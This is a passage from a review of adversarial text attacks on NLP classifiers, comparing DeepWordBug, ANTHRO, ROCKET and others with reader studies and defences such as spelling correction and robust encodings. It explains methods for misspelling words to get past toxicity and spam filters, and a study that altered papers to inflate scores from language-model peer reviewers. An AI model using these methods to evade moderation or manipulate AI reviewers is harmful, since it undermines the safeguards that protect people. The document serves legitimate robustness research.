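The 60.3% isn't an estimate of how often people would notice these attacks in ordinary life, because participants knew from the questionnaire that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. The researchers also aimed for an even spread of texts with between 5% and 40% of words changed, regardless of how many words the attacks usually change. Readers might notice misspellings more or less often than substituted words. Misspellings are easier to see, but readers can put them down to ordinary typing mistakes, which is harder to do with a phrase like "sappy motorbike".

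### Misspellings that people write

A misspelling has a better chance of passing as innocent if people often write it. In 2022, Le, Lee and colleagues, in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences, including tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments and search queries. Many were deliberate, such as "democRATs", "de-pres-sion" and "diiirty". They used the collection to build an attack called ANTHRO, which works as follows:

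1. Give every collected word a code for its sound. The code is based on Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames that ignores vowels and turns consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The new version also treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same character.
2. Group the spellings that share a code. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" end up in the same group.
3. To attack a word, take the spellings from its group that are within a small edit distance, which was 1 in the main tests.
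4. Replace words in order of importance, choosing the most damaging spelling each time, until the label changes.

Le and colleagues tested whether other attacks produce realistic misspellings. They generated every version that each attack could make of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments on news sites. They did the same on Reddit for five very common offensive words, counting only spellings that at least 50 people had used.

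| Attack | Found in news comments | Found on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% | 0 of 31 |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 126 of 244 |
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 266 of 323 |

The result for DeepWordBug is weak evidence about the 2018 attack, because Le and colleagues ran the OpenAttack version with its default settings, which replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. People rarely type these by accident, but readers may not notice them. Software can easily detect them. A program that converts look-alikes back to ordinary letters cut this version's success rate against BERT on toxic comments from 56% to 4%.

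TextBugger is a better guide to DeepWordBug's original edits, since it also deletes and swaps letters. Its 7.1% overstates how unnatural its misspellings are, because it could make about 152,000 misspellings of the 3,000 words, and many natural slips in rare words will never have appeared in the news comments. For the five common words, about half of its misspellings appeared on Reddit. ANTHRO scores high partly because it takes its spellings from similar comments.

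Le and colleagues then asked people to compare ANTHRO with TextBugger. They attacked a BERT classifier with 200 comments from a toxicity dataset and kept those on which both attacks succeeded. Raters saw the original comment with both altered versions and chose the version that better kept its meaning. In a separate task, they chose the version more likely to have been written by a human. The table gives ANTHRO's average score, where 0.5 means no preference.

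| Raters | Better kept the meaning | More likely human |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each average comes from roughly 50 observations. The paper's abstract describes these results as improvements of 50% in meaning preservation and 40% in stealth. These percentages measure how far the scores exceed 0.5, so they reflect how often raters preferred ANTHRO, not how much more meaning it kept.

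Raters preferred "stuupid" to "sutpid", "faiilure" to "faioure" and "ign0rant" to "ignorajt". They said ANTHRO's misspellings looked like genuine typos, kept the sound of the word or resembled things they had seen online. DeepWordBug's substitutions and insertions use random letters, which raters would presumably like no better than "faioure".

A text can look human and still arouse suspicion. The zero in "mor0ns" looks deliberate, so a moderator who sees it may conclude that the writer is trying to evade the filter. "Sutpid" may be safer for an attacker because it looks like a careless typo. Le and colleagues say that swaps such as "gabrage" for "garbage" can distort the meaning, which is hard to reconcile with Rayner's finding that people cope well with jumbled inner letters.

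### A reader test of DeepWordBug

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed DeepWordBug's output to people. The researchers had altered research papers so that language models acting as peer reviewers would score the papers higher. Besides DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, they used PuncAttack, which inserts punctuation into words ("c&onjunction"), and StyleAdv, which rewrites sentences in a biblical style. In the sentences it altered, DeepWordBug changed under 1% of the characters, compared with 7.6% for TextFooler and 13.6% for BERT-Attack.

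The readers were 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field. In one task, they saw an original paper and an altered one and had to say which was which. In the other, they saw one altered paper, knew which kind of attack had changed it, and had to find the affected paragraph. They could also answer that they couldn't tell.

| Attack | Level of the changes | Couldn't tell which paper | Chose the right paper | Found the right paragraph |
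|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Characters | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | Words | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 72% | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | Sentences | 24% | 73% | 21% |

The last two columns must leave out people who couldn't tell, since 55% and 62% add up to more than 100%. All the percentages fit 29 answers per question. For DeepWordBug, that would mean 16 people couldn't tell which paper it had altered and eight of the other 13 chose correctly, which is hardly better than guessing.

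When they had to look for misspellings, however, 24 of the 25 people who answered found the right paragraph. Lin and colleagues say their reader test confirmed that the attacks evade human perception, but this is true of DeepWordBug only when people aren't looking for typos, because a few misspellings are easy to overlook in a long paper.

Substituted words are harder to find because each is correctly spelt, even when the substitution reverses the meaning. In the paper's example of BERT-Attack, "implicit relation discovery" became "explicit relation discovery". People could fairly easily tell StyleAdv's rewrites from the originals, but few could locate the rewrites without an original for comparison.

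The peer-review test is very thin evidence about DeepWordBug. It involved about 29 readers, all specialists, and long documents with few errors. It didn't measure whether they understood the misspelt words, and they never saw anything like a short news item with most of its words misspelt. Other direct evidence from readers is hard to find. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed the human evaluations in earlier attack papers and listed none for DeepWordBug. Le and colleagues left it out of their ratings because it was less effective than TextBugger and ANTHRO.

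### Language models in place of readers

*LBA* replaces some of a text's words with synonyms. Like several of the rewriting studies, it used a language model to judge the altered texts. GPT-4o labeled each one and reported whether it fully understood the text, and the paper treats that reported understanding as a sign of fluency.

| Dataset | GPT-4o gave the correct label | GPT-4o "fully understood" the text |
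|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG's News | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 91.9% | 68.0% |

On AG's News, GPT-4o recognised the topic of most texts but reported fully understanding fewer than one in six. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a text is still clear. The low rates are hard to interpret, though, because the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o fully understood the original texts.

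Ten volunteers also labelled the sentiment of 50 altered film reviews per attack from each of the two film datasets. They correctly labelled 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its long ones. For all five attacks, their accuracy was within about four percentage points of GPT-4o's, although the texts came from runs with different query limits. GPT-4o therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for people for judging sentiment alone. The volunteers did not judge whether the texts were fluent or fully understandable, so the ratings of those qualities have no human check.

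Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, checked model judges more thoroughly, for a study that needed edits to change one aspect of a text and leave the rest alone. In one test, the judges compared original and edited restaurant reviews and assessed whether the sentiment about the food or the service was the same. Five people had already labelled each review. The judge gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human majority on 92% of pairs, about as often as one person agreed with the majority of the others. Qwen3-32B agreed on only 77–84%, mostly because it reported changes that people didn't.

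Klein also planted errors in edited product reviews that the judges had previously accepted. Even gpt-oss-120b, the more accurate judge in the first test, accepted 58–68% of the reviews in which the planted error made the opinion clearly stronger or weaker, and 26–32% of those with garbled word order and missing or repeated words. Requiring a second judge to agree cut these rates to at most 18% and 10%, but the pair also rejected many good edits. In the restaurant test, it rejected half of the edits that were correct according to the human labels.

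Judgements of fluency were the least consistent. The judges rated many unaltered informal texts as not fluent, so Klein counted only cases where an edit made a fluent text worse. Even then, when the edit replaced neutral words in restaurant reviews with synonyms, Qwen3-32B reported a loss of fluency in 51% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 8%. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a synonym attack appears fluent. Klein had no human ratings of fluency to show which judge was closer to readers, and planted no misspellings, so it is unknown whether either judge's ratings of DeepWordBug's typos would match people's.

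## Whether an attack has to look natural

Some researchers would reject much of DeepWordBug's output however well it fools a classifier. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An adversarial text has to pass unnoticed by the people who read it.
2. People notice heavily misspelt text.
3. Heavily misspelt text is therefore not a valid adversarial text.

Most people would notice errors in three-quarters of a news item's words, but they can miss a few typos in a long document. The disagreement is over whether an attack has to go unnoticed.

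### Two meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers often state without argument that an attack must look natural. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says an attack must be hard for people to notice, and lists DeepWordBug among the early attacks that limited only the visible change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that adversarial examples should be imperceptible "by definition", so that an attack neither changes a person's judgement nor makes anyone suspect an attack. Their attack, Charmer, can insert stray punctuation into words, so some of its output probably breaks this rule.

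*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, does give a reason for making attacks look natural. According to the survey, people easily spot invalid words and grammar checkers detect them, so texts containing them would probably do badly against a real system and are useful only for making a model more robust. But an attacker may face only one of these obstacles. For example, a spammer whose readers don't mind misspellings still has to get past software that corrects them.

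*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that aim for visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks like the original, from attacks that aim for semantic imperceptibility, where it has the same meaning.

Gao and colleagues defend DeepWordBug by appealing to meaning. If readers take the altered text to mean the same as the original, its correct label is unchanged, so a classifier that changes its prediction is wrong. This is a good argument whenever readers do understand the text, but it shows only that the classifier is wrong, and an attacker may need more than that.

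### What the attacker needs from the reader

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a definition that doesn't mention appearance. An adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They then ask what real attackers are free to submit, and distinguish five cases:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
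|---|---|
| A version that people can't distinguish from a given original | They found no compelling example |
| Any version of a given original that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | Getting past face recognition in disguise while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | Email spam |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

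In DeepWordBug's tests, as in the boxing-match case, the attack has to alter a text it is given, here one from a dataset. A spammer often has more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between wanting one particular message to get through and wanting any message to. A spammer who only needs to advertise a product can write a new email, and the recipient will never see an original to compare it with.

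Whether an attack has to look natural depends on the reader's interests as much as on the attacker's freedom. People watching a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or video filmed off someone's television. Similarly, members of an online group who alter spellings to get past a moderator want to understand each other and know why the words look strange. The target of an abusive comment isn't cooperating, but can still understand an insult with a letter missing.

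Spam is less clear-cut. The recipient has to understand the offer, and can do so despite a misspelling like "thuosands", but a strange-looking message may get fewer replies. That would reduce the spammer's profit without making the attack fail.

An essay is a much harder case for DeepWordBug. A student might alter a copied essay to get it past a plagiarism checker, but a teacher will read it too. An essay that begins like the altered gas email, with "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an", would lose marks even if the teacher never suspected an attack. One or two typos would probably do no harm.

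Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often benefit from less visible changes, because they can deny the attack more easily or use it for longer before anyone detects it. But they argue that an attacker who can't make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one. This is a reason not to require every altered version to be indistinguishable from the original, though appearance can still matter, as the disguise example shows.

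*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) argues that misspellings are a more realistic attack on spam filters and social media than word replacements. Replacing words requires dictionaries or word vectors, and finding good replacements requires knowledge of the model or unrestricted access to its predictions. Anyone can misspell a word, though readers must still be able to decipher it. This argument supports DeepWordBug's misspellings more than its method of ranking words, which also requires access to the model's predictions.

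### Putting naturalness second

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct case that text attacks need not look natural. Someone posting hate speech wants to get past the detector and convey the hateful meaning, and has no reason to hide the changes. The paper therefore ranks fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes and fluent language.

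They concede that spam and fake news get a better response when the text reads naturally, and they would sacrifice quality only when it conflicts with the main goals. They also limit the argument to security. Small changes may be important when researchers use adversarial texts for other purposes, such as adding training data.

To imitate attackers with no technical training, Chen and colleagues built a simple attack called ROCKET. It adds words typical of harmless texts to the start or end of a message, then makes random character edits to randomly chosen words, without ranking them, until the label changes. The team compared ROCKET with other attacks on BERT, using ten datasets and giving every attack only the predicted label. The table shows some of the success rates, including DeepWordBug's under two limits on its changes.

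| Dataset | DeepWordBug, 5 words | DeepWordBug, 25 words | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 56.4% | 85.4% | 56.8% | 72.4% |
| Toxic comments | 35.9% | 57.6% | 40.4% | 64.2% |
| Computer-generated reviews | 41.7% | 68.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Enron spam | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| SpamAssassin | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

People also rated how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning, with a maximum score of 2. On the disinformation task, which covers fake reviews, DeepWordBug scored 2.00 with either limit and BERT-Attack only 0.45. On toxic texts, ROCKET scored 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack's fluent substitutes had often removed the attacker's intended message.

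DeepWordBug did less well on toxic texts, and its score fell from 1.45 to 1.03 when the limit on changed words rose from 5 to 25. The extra changes fooled the classifier more often but lost more of the meaning. So even an attacker who doesn't care how a text looks can't misspell too much of it, because readers still have to understand the insult.

DeepWordBug almost never succeeded on spam, the usual example of an attack that needn't look natural. The test put it at a disadvantage because BERT returned only labels, not probabilities. With labels alone, a word's importance score is zero unless replacing that one word changes the label, so the ranking can't have helped much. The emails were also long, and BERT classified over 99% of them correctly before the attack. The result shows how much DeepWordBug depends on probabilities, but not how well it would do against a spam filter that returned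 them.

Chen and colleagues object to attacks that need a model's scores but not its gradients. They argue that such attacks suit neither real attackers, who see only the model's decisions, nor developers testing their own models, who can use the gradients. This objection would count against DeepWordBug even if its output read perfectly, but it is too sweeping, because some moderation services do return scores.

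In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) agree that people can usually see the difference between two versions of a text side by side, but reply that some attackers have to deceive a reader who sees only one. A fake review is no use if shoppers dismiss it as computer-generated. A phishing email has to get past the spam filter and then look plausible to a recipient who has been told in security training to look for errors.

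Tonni and colleagues treat suspicion as a matter of degree. In their example, a film review begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack changes "graced" to "gaced", which looks like a typo. TextFooler changes the same phrase to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is much harder to explain as a human mistake. Tonni and colleagues collected graded ratings of how suspicious such texts seem, trained a model to predict the ratings, and showed that an attack can use the predictions to produce less suspicious texts.

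In their 2023 reader study, Dyrmishi and colleagues went further, arguing that an unnatural text has a negligible effect on people because it either fails to convey its meaning or makes them suspect that a computer wrote it. This is plausible for phishing but not for abuse. Someone who reads "you are stuupid" may suspect that the writer was avoiding a filter and still be insulted.

Chen et al. and Tonni et al. mostly describe different attackers. A text has to look natural if the attacker needs to deceive the reader as well as the classifier. If the reader only has to understand the message, misspellings can be a reasonable choice, and the attacker's main problem is software that corrects them.

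### Spelling correction

Gao and colleagues tested this by running their altered news items through a Python spelling corrector before classifying them. Their network had classified 88.45% of the original items correctly.

| Edit to each attacked word | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after correction | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% | 92% |
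| Swap two letters | 14.77% | 77.34% | 85% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% | 82% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% | 65% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% | 56% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% | 26% |

The type of edit mattered a great deal once correction was applied, though it had hardly mattered before. An inserted letter leaves the original word's letters in place, so the corrector only has to remove the extra one. A deletion loses information. "Tem" could be "team", "term", "them", "item" or "stem", and a corrector that looks at one word at a time has little basis for choosing between them.

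Deleting two letters from a word worked best against the corrector, but it also makes the word harder to read. An attacker can therefore get past a simple corrector by giving up some of the readability that Gao and colleagues cited in defense of their attack.

An ordinary spelling check also works well against the one-letter edits of later versions. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) corrected the spelling of successful attack texts with LanguageTool. This eliminated 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. TextFooler mostly substitutes real words, so a spelling checker has little to correct.

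Gao and colleagues raised two objections to spelling correction. The corrector they used couldn't process texts in batches and added a lot of time. They also argued that an attacker might hide harmful content in a deliberate misspelling, and that once the corrector fixed it, the classifier couldn't tell the message from a normal one. Correction does remove a clue, since a filter might learn that people who write "vi@gra" are usually spammers, but it also restores the word "viagra", which the filter can recognise. A filter could use both clues by looking at the text before and after correction.

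The test also favoured the corrector because DeepWordBug chose its edits without taking the corrector into account. An attacker who can query the whole system, including the corrector, can look for misspellings that the corrector leaves alone or changes to the wrong word.

### Recognising words from context

A corrector that reads the whole sentence can resolve some of the ambiguity. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a separate neural network in front of the classifier to work out which word the writer intended. It builds on a "semi-character" network, which represents each word by three things:

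- its first letter;
- its last letter;
- the letters in between, without their order.

A recurrent network reads these representations in sequence and predicts the correct word at each position. The classifier then receives the predicted words instead of the original spelling.

The code page for this work, *adversarial misspellings* (2019), shows the network turning "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". The first two misspellings only rearrange inner letters, so "nicset" and "nicest" have the same representation. "Witsesed" is also missing an "n", so the network has to infer the word using what it learned from other sentences. Context also helps it choose between words such as "form" and "from", which share a representation.

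The method resembles the way people read jumbled words and has a similar weakness. Changing a word's first or last letter alters a part of the representation that the network normally relies on.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes a broader kind of repair. An attack usually makes a series of changes, each lowering the probability of the correct label. The defence trains a model to rewrite the attacked text and remove those changes before classification. An ordinary paraphraser, by contrast, might keep the meaning of a sentence but leave the harmful change in place. Because the rewriter works only on the text, the defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier.

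### Giving similar spellings the same code

A spelling corrector can always make a mistake, and stopping one attack in a test doesn't show that another will fail. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) wanted a guarantee, so the method in *Robust Encodings* gives the classifier a code in place of each word. Words that typos could make hard to tell apart get the same code.

Suppose the attacker may only swap neighbouring inner letters. "Heart", "haert" and "herat" then get one code, and an attacker who changes one into another changes nothing that the classifier can see. More generally, let B(x) be the set of all altered versions of a text x that the rules permit, let α be the function that turns a text into codes, and let f be the classifier. If

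α(x′) = α(x) for every x′ in B(x),

then f(α(x′)) = f(α(x)) for every such x′. No permitted edit can change the prediction, however cleverly the attacker chooses it.

Being right on every version of a text in B(x) is a stronger result than surviving a particular attack. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of texts for which it achieves this. After-attack accuracy can overestimate robust accuracy, since the attack may miss a version that would have fooled the classifier. When typos can produce only a few different codes for a text, the defender can check the prediction for each one.

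The guarantee means that the classifier can no longer distinguish some words. "Form" and "from", for example, are one swap apart, so they have to share a code. If the rules permit more kinds of typo, more words have to share codes. In the extreme case, every word has the same code, and the classifier is perfectly stable but useless. Jones and colleagues therefore look for groups of words that keep most typos from changing the code without merging too many words, which means that some typos can still change it.

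Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how much these defenses reduce accuracy on short film reviews that nobody had attacked. BERT alone classified 92.4% of the reviews correctly. Accuracy fell to 88.5% with the word-recognition network in front of it and to 83.9% with robust encodings. This loss affects everyone who uses the classifier, including people who write no misspellings.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then attacked both defences with Charmer. When they restricted Charmer to the kinds of edits the defences were designed for, robust encodings stopped nearly all its attempts and word recognition stopped a smaller share. Without those restrictions, Charmer got past both. They conclude that correcting typos can give a false sense of security.

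The restrictions were meant to keep each word recognisable, following the research on jumbled letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a sentence can keep its overall meaning even if one word becomes unreadable, so an attacker may not need to protect every word.

Whether these defences work therefore depends partly on whether an attack has to look natural. Robust encodings are very strong against an attacker who has to keep every word readable, but a spammer whose readers tolerate odd spellings can make edits that the guarantee doesn't cover. A defender has to choose which edits to cover based on what real attackers would do, and covering more edits will usually lower accuracy on ordinary text.

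### Training on unnatural texts

A defender might learn from a misspelt text even if nobody would send it. Gao and colleagues generated 20,000 altered texts from their training data, added the originals and trained the network on both for ten rounds. Accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly.

The network received the unknown token in place of most misspellings, so it can't have learned to read them. It more likely learned to rely on the words the attack left unchanged. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they attacked the network again after training. If they reused texts built against the old network, the 62% overestimates how well the new one would resist a fresh attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as a question of who moves first. A defender can learn to recognise the output of a fixed method more easily than that of an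 attacker who adapts to the new model.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one BERT model on film reviews that the Charmer attack had altered by a single character, and another on the output of TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens. They then attacked the trained models and compared them.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Success rate of one-character attacks | Success rate of TextFooler |
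|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| With one-character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| With replaced tokens | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training on character edits protected the model well against character edits and not at all against TextFooler's synonyms. Training on replaced tokens helped against TextFooler but not against character edits. (The paper says that it made the model more vulnerable to them, but the rise from 64.0% to 67.3% is smaller than the variation between training runs.)

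In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic attack texts, which are quick to generate, can help protect a model against realistic ones. They used DeepWordBug as the unrealistic attack because it takes 0.15 seconds per text, compared with 0.7 for TextFooler. They gave DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, one round of ordinary training and four rounds on altered texts. The table shows its accuracy under attack.

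| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training only | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on DeepWordBug's texts helped in every case, but always less than training on TextFooler's. Continuing for up to 20 rounds, with new misspelt texts each time, didn't close the gap. The paper reports the largest difference as 16.94 percentage points, for tweets attacked by PWWS. The difference is 24 points for tweets attacked by TextFooler, although that comparison favours the model trained on TextFooler's output.

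Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the model's internal vectors. DeepWordBug and TextFooler moved texts in similar directions, which would explain why training on misspellings helped at all. But DeepWordBug's texts ended up close together, while TextFooler's were more spread out and reached areas that DeepWordBug's never did.

The experiment is weaker evidence about realism. It counts TextFooler and PWWS as realistic on the grounds that synonym attacks preserve meaning and grammar and avoid suspicion, but readers in other studies often disagreed. It does show that training on misspellings gives limited protection against synonym attacks. It didn't measure how well training on either kind of attack protects against misspellings.

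The same study covered network traffic and malware, where realism is easier to define because an altered file or data flow either works or doesn't. For detecting traffic from hijacked computers, training on impossible examples gave complete protection against the realistic attack that the researchers tested. For malware, it gave little or none. So unrealistic training examples can be useful, but only if they resemble the attacks that the model will face.

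Attacks on spam and abuse filters include misspellings. Chen and colleagues note that most research on defences has focused on synonym attacks, which they think real attackers seldom use. They recommend testing against simple character edits instead. In their tests of defended models, DeepWordBug and ROCKET consistently did better than the attacks that replace words.
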